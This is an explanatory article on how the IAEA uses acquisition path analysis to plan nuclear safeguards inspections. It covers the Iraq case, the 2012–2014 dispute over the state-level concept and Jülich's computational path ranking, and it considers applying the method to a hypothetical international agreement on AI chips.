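# How the IAEA ranks routes to weapons material, and how the method would apply to AI chips

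## Background: nuclear safeguards and the making of an AI chip

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body in Vienna that inspects civil nuclear programmes, uses acquisition path analysis to plan inspections. For each state, its analysts list the technically plausible routes to material for a nuclear weapon, without judging whether the government intends to take any of them. The agency then uses the list to decide where its limited number of inspectors should look.

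Inspectors are scarce relative to what they have to cover. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That averages about sixteen verifications per state per year, and a country with dozens of reactors requires far more than that. In the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), the director general complained that the facilities and material under inspection kept growing while the budget did not keep pace.

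An international limit on AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, would put its inspectors in a similar position. No such agreement is in force, so applying the method to chips is still hypothetical.

### What inspectors check, and under which agreements

Safeguards are the measures the IAEA uses to check that a state keeps its nuclear material in peaceful use. The state first submits a declaration of what material it holds and where. Inspectors then visit those places, measure what they find, take samples, and leave cameras and seals to detect any movement between visits. Material and facilities are "declared" if the state has reported them and "undeclared" if it should have reported them but did not.

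A declaration has to be correct, meaning its entries are accurate, and complete, meaning it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the listed places. Completeness is much harder to establish because a hidden plant is not on the list, so inspectors need some other reason to look for it.

The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (Mayhew, 2020) gives this amount as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

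A state could break its undertakings by removing declared material from a monitored site, which is called diversion. It could also misuse a declared facility, for instance by running undeclared uranium through a plant that inspectors visit regularly. Or it could build a facility that it never reports. The IAEA aims to detect all three in every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities.

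According to the IAEA's *Safeguards legal framework*, comprehensive safeguards agreements are for the non-nuclear-weapon states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 treaty that restricts the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, have voluntary offer agreements, under which the IAEA may apply safeguards only at facilities that the state has made eligible. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, have item-specific agreements that cover only the material and facilities named in each text. In mid-2025 the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force. Subtracting the five states with voluntary offer agreements and the three with item-specific agreements leaves 183 with comprehensive ones.

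The United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place, are both nuclear-weapon states, so neither has ever been subject to comprehensive safeguards. An agreement on AI chips would have to require a degree of openness from them that the nuclear system requires only from other states.

Many states have added a second agreement, the additional protocol. The IAEA's governing board approved its model text in 1997. It widens what the state reports and where inspectors may go. According to the IAEA's summary, the state reports on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and on nuclear research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors get short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site, and they may take environmental samples away from declared locations when they need to. The state also reports the manufacture and export of sensitive nuclear equipment,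 and inspectors may visit the places that make or import it. This last provision is the closest nuclear precedent for tracking chip-making machines.

States with comprehensive agreements that adopt the protocol must accept all of it, while IAEA rules let other states choose which measures to accept. The protocol also allows the agency, after further evaluation, to draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a state has stayed in peaceful use. Without the protocol, the agency reports this only for the material the state has declared. The evaluation is slow. According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), issued by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), 75 states have the broader conclusion, and another 63 with both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol in force are still waiting for it.

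### Iraq and the turn to the whole state

The protocol exists largely because of Iraq. Iraq had a comprehensive agreement with the IAEA, and for years inspectors visited the facilities it had declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspections under a United Nations Security Council resolution uncovered a secret weapons programme. According to Mayhew, Iraq had tried to conceal uranium enrichment by electromagnetic separation, gas centrifuge, and laser and chemical methods, as well as laboratory-scale plutonium separation. He cites one estimate that the programme could have produced a weapon by autumn 1993 if it had gone undetected.

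In its annual statement for 1990, the IAEA said it was reasonable to conclude that the material under its safeguards remained in peaceful use or was otherwise accounted for. This conclusion covered only material the agency knew about. A year later, the agency conceded that states could break their agreements without being noticed, particularly at undeclared sites. In 1992, anomalies in North Korea's first declaration suggested that the country had reprocessed more spent fuel than it had reported.

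Experts still disagree about whether the earlier practice was a choice or a legal constraint. Laura Rockwood, a specialist in safeguards law, holds that inspectors concentrated on declared sites for practical reasons. The standard comprehensive agreement supports her view, since it refers to "all" nuclear material in "all" peaceful activities. Valery Bytchkov, whom Mayhew interviewed, replies that the detailed procedures in the second half of the agreement assume facility-by-facility inspection, so the agency needed a new instrument to do more. In February 1992, the IAEA's board affirmed that the agreements cover undeclared material too. Five years later it approved the additional protocol, which provided the kind of new instrument Bytchkov considers necessary.

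The lesson for inspection planning was that the IAEA had been directing its effort at what states declared. It had set the frequency and intensity of inspections by type of facility and quantity of material, with little thought for the state as a whole. Inspectors therefore spent much of their effort on countries with large, honestly reported nuclear industries and none on secret plants elsewhere. Once the agency undertook to look for undeclared activity, it could no longer rely on a state's own list of facilities to decide where to look. It needed to assess what the state could plausibly build, and it came to use acquisition path analysis to do so.

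Such an account does not give inspectors access. The agency knows very well which routes deserve attention in Iran, but it cannot at present inspect them. Iran has not let inspectors into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and the agency has been unable since then to verify some 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency's goal, restated in IAEA (2026), is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, although Iran told it in June 2025 that the plant existed.

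### From design to data centre

More organizations handle an AI chip than handle a kilogram of enriched uranium, and most of them are in different countries. First, engineers at a company such as Nvidia, the American market leader, or its rivals AMD, Google and Huawei design the processor's circuits in software and produce a file. Anyone who obtains the file can copy it at no cost, and an inspector has nothing to weigh or seal. Physical control becomes possible only when someone tries to manufacture the chip.

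Chips are made in a fab, a factory that builds them on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The most demanding machine in a fab is the scanner, which prints the circuit pattern. It projects light by way of a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive film, then moves the wafer and repeats the exposure until the wafer is covered. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so an EUV scanner works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. It produces the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin.

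ASML of the Netherlands makes all the world's EUV scanners. It also leads in DUV scanners, but the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon sell them too, and fabs around the world already own many. A DUV scanner can print finer features than a single exposure allows if the fab exposes the same layer several times with different masks. This takes longer and spoils more chips, but it works well enough that China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, produces AI processors for Huawei without any EUV scanners. An agreement to monitor only EUV scanners would not cover chips made this way.

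The fab deposits a layer of material, prints a pattern on it, and etches away what the pattern leaves exposed. It repeats this cycle dozens of times over several months. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about sixty processors the size of the one in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the world's advanced processors, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements. Other manufacturers include SMIC, as well as Samsung and Intel, which have their own EUV scanners.

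An AI chip's processor sits idle when data reaches it too slowly, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory. This memory is made of stacked memory chips wired together vertically, which lets far more data reach the processor at once. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three firms make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

In the dominant packaging process for frontier chips, which TSMC calls CoWoS, the packager mounts the processor and several memory stacks side by side on a slice of silicon that connects them. Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative to TSMC for this step at comparable scale or yield. Manufacturers test the processors electrically while they are still on the wafer and test the finished package again, mostly on machines from Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States. These tests separate working chips from scrap. Without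 access to the results, inspectors could not tell whether a fab that reported an unusually high number of defective chips in a month had really thrown them away.

Server makers then mount the chips, commonly eight to a machine, and operators install the servers in data centres, which supply power, cooling and fast links between the servers. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, from the research group Epoch AI.

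They argue that the supply chain is narrow enough to make it feasible to monitor production and, as a last resort, to halt it. This seems right for the most advanced chips. The nuclear case is different, because a state that mines or buys uranium can in principle do everything else on its own territory. No state at present has every stage of advanced chip production within its borders, so most routes to a large stock of undeclared chips involve a shipment across a border or depend on imported equipment.

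### What an agreement would count

Chips differ in speed, so an agreement needs a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of a single H100, which performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training. A chip three times as fast counts as three H100-equivalents. The conversion is approximate, because chips with the same raw speed can differ in memory and in how well they work together, but it lets inspectors add up a stock of different chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also relate the unit to electricity use, equating about 10,000 H100-equivalents with a 10-megawatt facility, or one kilowatt per chip including cooling and other equipment.

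The most fully drafted treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> total operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. To make this enforceable, the agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

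Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a reasonable figure for a large training run, would take about eighteen days to reach the level at which monitoring starts and about five years to reach the banned level. Ten thousand would reach the banned level in three days. The cap thus leaves room for small violations but makes large ones very slow, provided that nobody links several such clusters. It is also small compared with a fab's output, since a single wafer of H100s, once packaged, would provide more than three times the number allowed, even after a normal number of rejects.

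Scher and his co-authors concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Koopmanschap and Barten compare their proposal with seven others, one from 2024 by Wasil and colleagues and six from 2025 by Aguirre, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart. Six of the eight would track chips as they are produced, but only three would send inspectors into fabs and only two would control the export of fab equipment. A state could obtain undeclared chips by misusing a declared scanner, building a secret fab, importing tools, diverting finished chips or stockpiling them before the agreement begins, and each measure guards against some of these routes better than others.

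## How the IAEA turns paths into inspection effort

The IAEA decides how many inspectors to send where under the state-level concept, its practice of planning safeguards for a state as a whole rather than facility by facility. The agency has used the name since 2004, but the practice is older. According to IAEA (2013), the board asked the director general between 1991 and 1993 to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct, and it approved earlier reporting of nuclear facility designs.

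Several governments had questions about the 2013 report. The IAEA held six technical meetings with member states between January and July 2014, then issued a longer explanation, the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). It marked the document for official use only, but the blog Arms Control Law has posted a copy.

For each state, a team of IAEA staff called the state evaluation group carries out the acquisition path analysis and drafts the state-level approach, the agency's internal plan for that state. The group also prepares each year's programme of inspections.

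### From the agreement to a list of paths

The group begins with what the agency calls generic objectives, which are the same for every state with the same type of agreement. Comprehensive agreements have three: to detect diversion from declared sites, undeclared production or processing at those sites, and undeclared material or activity elsewhere in the state. A voluntary offer agreement with a nuclear-weapon state has only one, to detect the withdrawal of material from the facilities the agency has selected, so the analysis is narrower.

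Generic objectives, such as detecting undeclared activity in a country, are too broad for deciding which buildings to inspect. From the late 1980s, the agency filled this gap with the Safeguards Criteria, a rulebook that listed the inspection activities for each type of facility. It used three probabilities of detection, 20, 50 and 90 per cent, with higher ones for material that a state could use directly in a weapon. Inspectors also had to be able to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of the same materials in irradiated fuel within three months, and of uranium that still needed enrichment or irradiation within a year.

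The Criteria based these rules on an analysis of diversion paths. They assumed that any state might be able to process diverted material for a weapon, so they did not adjust the time limits to a state's abilities. They also listed only the activities, not the objectives behind them. The IAEA conceded in 2014 that its staff then concentrated more on completing the listed activities than on achieving those objectives.

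Under the state-level concept, the evaluation group works out the objectives for each state. The agency keeps its guide to the analysis internal, but its reports to member states show the main steps.

The analysts first establish what the state has and what it could build. They look at its nuclear facilities, its stocks of nuclear material and their movement between sites, its nuclear research, and its trade in nuclear equipment. They pay particular attention to whether the state could build an enrichment or reprocessing plant on its own. Most of this information comes from the state's own reports and inspections. The rest comes from other governments' export declarations and from open sources such as scientific papers.

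The analysts then identify the technically plausible paths and break each one into steps. Each path ends with material in a form suitable for a weapon, and the analysts do not consider how the state would design or assemble the weapon. They estimate how long each path would take. Finally, they write a technical objective for each step, which is to detect that step.

### One path, step by step

The 2014 document gives the example of a state that has declared two facilities, a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. A conversion plant changes uranium from one chemical form into another, for example to prepare it for enrichment or use in fuel. On one path to plutonium, the state removes some declared uranium from the plant and makes it into targets in a secret workshop. Targets are pieces of uranium designed to sit in a reactor and absorb neutrons. The state irradiates them in the declared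 research reactor, where part of the uranium turns into plutonium. In a second secret facility, it dissolves the targets and chemically separates the plutonium, which is known as reprocessing.

| Step | Where it happens | Technical objective | Generic objective it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove uranium | Declared conversion plant | Detect the diversion of declared uranium | Diversion from declared sites |
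| Make targets | Secret workshop | Detect undeclared target manufacture | Undeclared activity in the state |
| Irradiate targets | Declared research reactor | Detect misuse of the reactor | Undeclared production at declared sites |
| Separate plutonium | Secret reprocessing facility | Detect undeclared reprocessing | Undeclared activity in the state |

The four steps serve all three generic objectives, and two of the steps take place where inspectors already go. The state has to hide every step, because the agency needs to notice only one if it does so in time and follows up on what it finds.

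A second example in the same document shows that the location of a step matters as much as the process. The state reprocesses spent reactor fuel in a declared hot cell, a shielded room where operators handle radioactive material by remote control. The chemistry is similar to that in the first example, but the step now counts as misuse of a declared site. Inspectors can visit the hot cell and check that it still matches the design the state submitted, whereas they would have to find a secret plant before they could inspect it. An analyst who listed the step only as "reprocessing" would not know whether to plan for visits or a search.

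### Estimating how long a path takes

In 2019, the agency began a project to make its evaluation groups work more consistently. It finished the project in 2023 and completed the new internal procedure in 2024. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), an annual report to its member states, describes the result. The procedure applies to states that have a comprehensive agreement, an additional protocol and the broader conclusion.

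Estimates about secret plants were probably the largest source of inconsistency. Analysts have to estimate how quickly a state could process material in a facility that they have never seen and that may not exist, so two competent groups could easily imagine different plants and reach different answers. The agency therefore defined a model undeclared facility, with standard times for processing one significant quantity of nuclear material. Experts from thirteen countries, including the United States and Russia, and from the European Commission helped define it. They also specified the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build and run undeclared facilities.

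An evaluation group can now compare a state's actual capabilities with this specification. For steps at declared facilities, the procedure bases the time estimate on the facility's technical features, since the agency already knows its design.

Standard times make the estimates for different states comparable, but not necessarily accurate. If the experts chose too long a processing time, analysts will underestimate the danger in every state they assess with it, whereas previously one group's mistake would have affected only one state.

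The agency sorts paths into three classes by how long the state would need to complete them: near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years), and long term (five years or more). Because the classes are broad, an error of a few months changes a path's class only if the estimate is close to a boundary. The classes are measured in years because they cover the whole path, whereas the much shorter time limits in the Safeguards Criteria applied only to detecting that declared material had gone missing.

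The agency then sets a path coverage goal for each path, which is the level of detection it wants for the path as a whole. The goal depends on the path's length and the kinds of steps in it. It is highest for short paths that involve diverting separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or misusing an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The agency has a legal basis for treating paths unequally, because the standard comprehensive agreement requires it to concentrate on material from which a state could readily make weapons and to keep verification of other material to a minimum, so long as this does not hamper safeguards.

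Path length depends on technical ability, so an industrial country with an enrichment plant and a spotless record will tend to have shorter paths, and therefore higher goals, than a poor country whose conduct looks suspicious. The state's record does have some influence. The agency also considers the type of agreement and the conclusion it has drawn about the state, so the same path could have different goals in two countries. The IAEA says this lets it differentiate between states without discriminating, although some governments have accused it of bias.

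### From a goal for the path to targets for its steps

Inspectors and analysts can only look for the steps of a path, so the agency has to translate each path coverage goal into performance targets, which are the levels of detection it wants for individual steps. It has not published the rule it uses to set these targets, but elementary probability gives an idea of the choices involved.

Suppose that the agency has a chance *p* of detecting each step, and that success or failure at one step has no effect on the others. The chance of detecting at least one of *n* steps is then

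1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

As an illustration, the old detection levels from the Safeguards Criteria can be applied to the path from the conversion plant. If the agency aimed for a 50 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of uranium, 20 per cent for the secret manufacture of targets, 50 per cent for misuse of the reactor and 50 per cent for secret reprocessing, its chance of missing all four would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. It would therefore have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the path, even though its chance of detecting any single step would be no higher than 50 per cent.

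Suppose the state could also take spent fuel from the same reactor and reprocess it in the same secret facility. With a 50 per cent chance of detection at each of these two steps, the agency would detect the second path only 75 per cent of the time. It could reach 90 per cent by raising the detection target for secret reprocessing to 80 per cent. This would also raise the chance of detecting the first path to 96 per cent, because both paths include that step. For this reason, among others, the 2014 document gives higher priority to technical objectives that cover several paths.

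Alternatively, the agency could raise the target for diversion of spent fuel to 80 per cent and leave reprocessing at 50. The second path would again reach 90 per cent. This option leaves the first path unchanged, but it is probably much cheaper, since inspectors can count spent fuel, seal it and watch it with cameras, while they may not know where to look for a secret plant. Under the revised procedure, the agency considers whether effective measures are available and how efficient they are when it sets performance targets. It then looks for the best set of targets across all of a state's paths.

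Such a procedure could lead the agency back towards its practice before 1991. If detection takes less effort at declared sites than elsewhere, an efficient plan will rely on declared sites wherever it can. The path coverage goals limit this tendency because some paths, such as a secret enrichment plant supplied from an unreported uranium mine, have no declared steps. Work at declared facilities cannot directly detect any step on such a path, so the agency can reach its goal only by looking for undeclared activity. The effort it puts into this search depends on how high it has set the goal.

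Assuming that the steps are independent also probably overstates the chance of detection. A government that is good at deceiving inspectors at the conversion plant is likely to be good at it in the reactor hall too. In the extreme case, the agency misses the steps that are easier to detect only when it also misses the harder ones. Its chance of detecting at least one of the four steps is then no higher than its chance of detecting the easiest one. In the example, that would be 50 per cent instead of 90.

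### Looking for steps at undeclared sites

To detect undeclared steps, the agency combines fieldwork with analysis at its headquarters and regional offices. The most important field measure is complementary access, meaning visits that an additional protocol allows beyond ordinary inspections. Inspectors use these visits to check places where an undeclared step might leave evidence, such as research laboratories and equipment workshops.

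At headquarters, analysts collect information about the state, check it and look for inconsistencies. They may run extra searches on sensitive technologies. They also reassess whether the state has become able to develop enrichment, reactors or reprocessing, and how often they do so depends on the performance targets. Analysts use satellite images in this work, and the agency bought more than 2,800 commercial ones in 2025, according to Xinhua.

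In the example, headquarters staff might notice that the state had bought equipment suited to reprocessing, or that one of its laboratories had stopped publishing on the subject. Either observation could justify a request for complementary access, even though it would not prove anything.

A performance target for such a step is less exact than one for a declared site. When inspectors measure a random sample of items in a store, statisticians can calculate the inspectors' chance of noticing that a given number are missing. The chance that an analyst will recognise a hidden plant in a satellite image is much harder to calculate. A target for how often analysts must repeat an assessment guarantees a certain amount of effort, but the effort may not find anything.

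The agency has fewer options in states without an additional protocol. It can use the measures in the comprehensive agreement, study the information it has and ask the government for clarification. If it considers the state's information inadequate, it may carry out a special inspection. It can do even less in 13 states with very small nuclear programmes that still have an old version of the small quantities protocol, a supplement to that agreement. The old version suspends the agency's right to verify anything on site, so analysts may still list paths for these states but cannot use the list to plan inspections. The IAEA no longer draws a safeguards conclusion for them.

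### From targets to a year's inspections

Once it has the performance targets, the evaluation group chooses safeguards measures. Where possible, the state-level approach names more than one measure for each technical objective, so the agency can compare costs and switch if one proves impractical. The group then sets the frequency and intensity of each activity. At a facility, frequency means the number of inspections per year, and intensity means how much inspectors do on each visit.

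One visit can serve several objectives. At the research reactor in the example, inspectors could count the spent fuel and look for signs of secret targets on the same day. If the conversion plant is nearby, they could visit it on the same trip. The group accounts for these overlaps to keep the number of visits low.

The IAEA can reduce the number of inspections further if the state agrees to random ones. In one arrangement, the operator regularly submits records of the plant's activities to an electronic "mailbox", which timestamps them and prevents the operator from withdrawing them. Inspectors arrive at short notice on randomly chosen days and compare the records with what they find. Since the operator cannot know which entries they will check, a few visits can deter false entries throughout the year. Cameras and radiation detectors that send their data to headquarters also replace some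 visits.

The agency allows six facts about a state, which it calls state-specific factors, to influence the plan. It describes the list as exhaustive and excludes political considerations from it.

| State-specific factor | Examples | What it influences |
|---|---|---|
| Type of agreement and the agency's conclusion | Whether the state has the broader conclusion | Objectives, available measures and inspection planning |
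| Nuclear fuel cycle and technical capabilities | Facilities, material, ability to build an enrichment plant | The paths and the priority of each technical objective |
| Capabilities of the national or regional accounting authority | Whether it has its own inspectors and equipment | Scope for joint inspections and shared data |
| Agency's ability to use certain measures there | Remote monitoring, unannounced visits | Choice, frequency and intensity of measures |
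| Cooperation between state and agency | Punctual reports, visas, access to sites | Focus, frequency and intensity of activities |
| Agency's experience in the state | Unresolved anomalies, power cuts, delays in shipping samples | Choice, frequency and intensity of measures |

Technical capability has the most influence on a state's paths to weapons material. If a state delays inspectors' visas, the agency may have to change how it covers the state's existing paths, but the delay does not give the state a shorter path to plutonium. The agency can judge cooperation partly by objective standards, because the agreements set deadlines for reports and rules for access. Judging how well a government responds to questions is more subjective.

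Several levels of senior managers and a departmental committee review the state-level approach before the head of the safeguards department approves it. The agency consults the state, particularly about measures in the field. The evaluation group then writes an annual implementation plan that specifies the coming year's work. To evaluate the results, the agency checks whether its staff carried out all the planned activities, whether they did so well enough to reach the intended level, and whether the activities met the technical objectives. If inspectors find an anomaly during the year, they follow it up with the state in addition to the planned work.

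The agency now uses software for part of the planning. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that the agency developed during the revision. Three of the paper's four authors work in the agency's safeguards department. An evaluation group uses Pathfinder to conduct the path analysis and to apply the agency's path coverage goals in a standard way. The group also uses it to assign performance targets to the technical objectives. Pathfinder then gives the minimum frequency and intensity of safeguards measures needed to meet those targets.

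The group can plan more than this minimum, and it still has to choose among the available measures and decide what to enter into Pathfinder. Two groups that enter the same information should get the same answer, but they may disagree on what to enter, such as whether a state's engineers could build a working centrifuge plant within five years. Pathfinder uses information about what a state could do and does not predict which path it would prefer. Researchers have tried to predict that with game theory.

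### The results so far

By the end of 2023, the agency had written or updated state-level approaches for 30 states with the refined method. It added three new ones and twelve updates between July 2024 and June 2025, bringing the total to 45. That was 60 per cent of the states with the broader conclusion for 2024, which DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024* puts at 75.

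The agency has the most confidence in these states. It is still adapting the method for states that lack the broader conclusion or an additional protocol, and will consider nuclear-weapon states and those with item-specific agreements later. Iran, which has the best-known disputed nuclear programme, has never received the broader conclusion, so the revised procedure does not yet apply to it.

The revision has barely changed the amount of fieldwork. In almost all the states, the expected average number of field activities per year stayed the same or fell, and in a few it rose slightly. Within states, inspectors shifted their attention from some activities to others. The IAEA says this outcome was consistent with the need to stay within the safeguards department's existing resources.

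One explanation is that the earlier plans were already about right in total and needed only some redistribution. This is plausible because most of these states had state-level approaches before the revision, which the agency had been adjusting for years. Another is that the agency set its goals at a level it could afford. An inspectorate that chooses its own goals can always meet them on a fixed budget. The agency reports that the revised procedure gives consistent, well-documented and reproducible results, but goals that were too low would also give reproducible results.

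Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct because the agency has not published the numbers. It has said that short and sensitive paths get higher path coverage goals, but not whether "higher" means 90 per cent or 60. It has also not released the performance targets, the processing times of the model facility or the state-level approaches. The detection probabilities in the old Safeguards Criteria are known, so outsiders can say more about how strict the old system was than about how strict the new one is.

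Some of this secrecy is justified, because a government that knew the target for every step on its own territory could choose the path that the agency covers least well. The case for secrecy is weaker for general standards, such as the goal for all near-term paths that involve separated plutonium. Publishing that goal would reveal little about any particular site, and it would let other states judge whether the goal is high enough.

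Future reports may contain even less than the 2025 report. The agency prepared that report and its predecessor, the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2024), because its General Conference, the yearly meeting of all member states, had requested each one in a resolution the year before. RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026) quotes Russia's mission in Vienna as saying that the conference in September 2026 failed to agree on any of its five customary resolutions, including the one on safeguards. If that account is right, the agency has no such request for 2027, although the director general could still decide to report.

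## Can paths be ranked objectively?

The IAEA, some of its member states and a group of researchers in Germany disagree about whether a ranking of paths that depends on expert judgement can be objective.

To rank paths, the agency's Secretariat (its staff under the director general) relies on experts who follow common standards. Researchers at Germany's Forschungszentrum Jülich want software to compute the ranking, so that anyone with the same inputs can repeat the calculation. Critics among the member states, prominently Russia, feared that the agency would treat states unequally and rely on other governments' intelligence.

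These groups mean different things by "objective". The Jülich researchers mostly want a ranking that others can reproduce, while the critics want one that treats states alike. A ranking could meet both standards and still be inaccurate, for example if the method overestimated every state's path length by two years.

### The dispute of 2012 to 2014

The agency had used the term "state-level concept" for eight years before any member state seriously challenged it. At a board meeting in June 2012, several governments said they could not tell how the concept differed from earlier practice, or in which states the agency was already applying it. That year, Russia accused the Secretariat of making safeguards decisions "behind closed doors".

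Mayhew, who interviewed former diplomats and agency officials, gives several reasons for the timing. In 2010 the head of the safeguards department gave a speech that made the concept sound new. Agency documents described safeguards as "information-driven", which some governments took to mean driven by intelligence, and the agency dropped the phrase after 2011. In June 2011 the board found Syria in breach of its agreement, largely on the basis of US intelligence. A year later, the agency's annual safeguards report described state-specific factors and evaluation groups in more detail than before. The agency had not consulted the board about these procedures.

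The General Conference asked for an explanation, but the director general's August 2013 report met with more hostility. Some delegates said they had never seen terms such as "acquisition pathways". Some feared that the agency would use the concept to introduce measures from the additional protocol in states that had not accepted one. Others thought that developing countries would suffer if the agency considered the technical capabilities of national accounting authorities. Agency officials contradicted one another about whether the concept was the same as integrated safeguards, the combined set of measures the agency already used in states with the broader conclusion.

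The Secretariat then invited governments to submit questions and organised its 2014 technical meetings around them. The document that followed explained that the state-specific factors set no minimum standard for the broader conclusion. If a national authority is weak, the agency's inspectors must do more of the work. Some of the most vocal critics received the document well, and the General Conference recorded that the concept would create no new rights or obligations.

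Russia still objected. In October 2014 Grigory Berdennikov, its representative on the board, complained that the agency expected states to "simply trust the Secretariat's choice of information" and warned that it could become a supranational intelligence body.

The agency replies that third-party information is a very small part of what it uses, and that it checks this information before acting on it. Mayhew adds that the agency has rejected false intelligence from a powerful member. When the United States used falsified information to justify invading Iraq, the agency quickly concluded that the information was "not authentic".

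This is a good answer to the charge that the agency believes whatever it receives, but a weaker one to Berdennikov's complaint about selection. Governments probably pass on intelligence about their adversaries more readily than about their allies, so even if every item is genuine, the agency may learn more about some countries' hidden capabilities than others'. Path analysis ignores a state's intentions but depends on its capabilities, so it could find more short paths in the countries that foreign intelligence services watch most closely.

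The critics also had some reason to suspect that a state's conduct might affect the ranking. *Prioritizing Acquisition Pathways in the State Level Concept* (2012), a study from the US Los Alamos National Laboratory, discussed ranking paths by a state's capabilities and its assumed strategy for acquiring weapons. It also covered behaviour such as transparency and cooperation. The study was meant to avoid subjective judgements about states, but it is hard to assume a government's strategy without making such judgements.

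### A ranking by computer

The Jülich researchers share some of the critics' distrust of expert judgement. In a 2015 article in the *Journal of Nuclear Materials Management*, they proposed replacing reasoning in words with a standard, documented calculation. Listner, Canty and colleagues explain how the calculation works in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*.

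The analyst begins with a network whose points are forms of nuclear material, such as natural uranium or spent fuel, and whose lines are processes that turn one form into another. A process can be diversion from a declared facility, misuse of a declared facility, processing in a secret facility or undeclared import. If a state has no enrichment plant, the analyst deletes the lines for misusing one, but the lines for secret enrichment stay in the network for every state.

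Experts then grade each process for technical difficulty, time and cost. A grade of 0 means very attractive to the state and 3 means very unattractive. The average of the three grades is the weight of that step.

Software lists the paths with a depth-first search. It follows one chain of processes until the chain reaches weapons-usable material or a dead end, then goes back to the last junction and tries another branch. Once it has tried every branch, it adds up the weights along each path and sorts the paths by total, with the most attractive first. The researchers keep the unattractive paths on the list because a state might choose one if inspectors ignored it.

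The state with a conversion plant and a research reactor can again serve as an illustration. The weights below are invented.

| Path | Weights of the steps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Divert spent fuel; reprocess it in secret | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Divert uranium; enrich it in secret | 1 + 3 | 4 |
| Divert uranium; make targets in secret; irradiate them in the declared reactor; reprocess them in secret | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 4 |
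| Mine uranium, convert it, make fuel, run a reactor and reprocess the fuel, all in secret | 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 1 | 10 |

Adding up weights has odd effects. Secret enrichment has the worst possible grades here, yet the path that includes it ties with a path of four fairly easy steps. The total also depends on how finely the analyst divides the work. If making targets counted as two steps with a weight of 1 each, the third path would look less attractive, although the state would have the same work to do. The Jülich group limits this problem by starting from the IAEA's physical model, a standard description of the materials and processes that lead to weapons material. Averaging the grades is also a problem, because a step that is quick and cheap but almost impossible technically could have grades of 3, 0 and 0, and so a weight of only 1.

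The result also depends on the experts' opinions. If they gave secret reprocessing a weight of 2 instead of 1, the path through secret enrichment would move ahead of the path through the declared reactor. Anyone with the grades could trace the change to that one judgement, which is harder with a written assessment. The calculation would not help them decide whether 1 or 2 was correct.

### The game between state and inspectorate

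A ranking does not by itself show how to divide inspection effort. If inspectors watched only the most attractive path, the state could take the next one. The Jülich method therefore treats the problem as a game in which the state either complies or cheats along one of the paths. The inspectorate chooses a combination of technical objectives, each with a cost and a probability of detecting certain steps.

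From best to worst, the state ranks the outcomes as an undetected violation, compliance without an alarm, a false alarm and a detected violation. The inspectorate ranks them as compliance without an alarm, a false alarm, a detected violation and an undetected violation.

The software searches for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. It then scores the inspectorate's result from 0 per cent, where the state cheats with no chance of detection, to 100 per cent, where the state complies and there are no false alarms. The analyst can repeat the calculation for different budgets to find the cheapest plan that reaches a given score.

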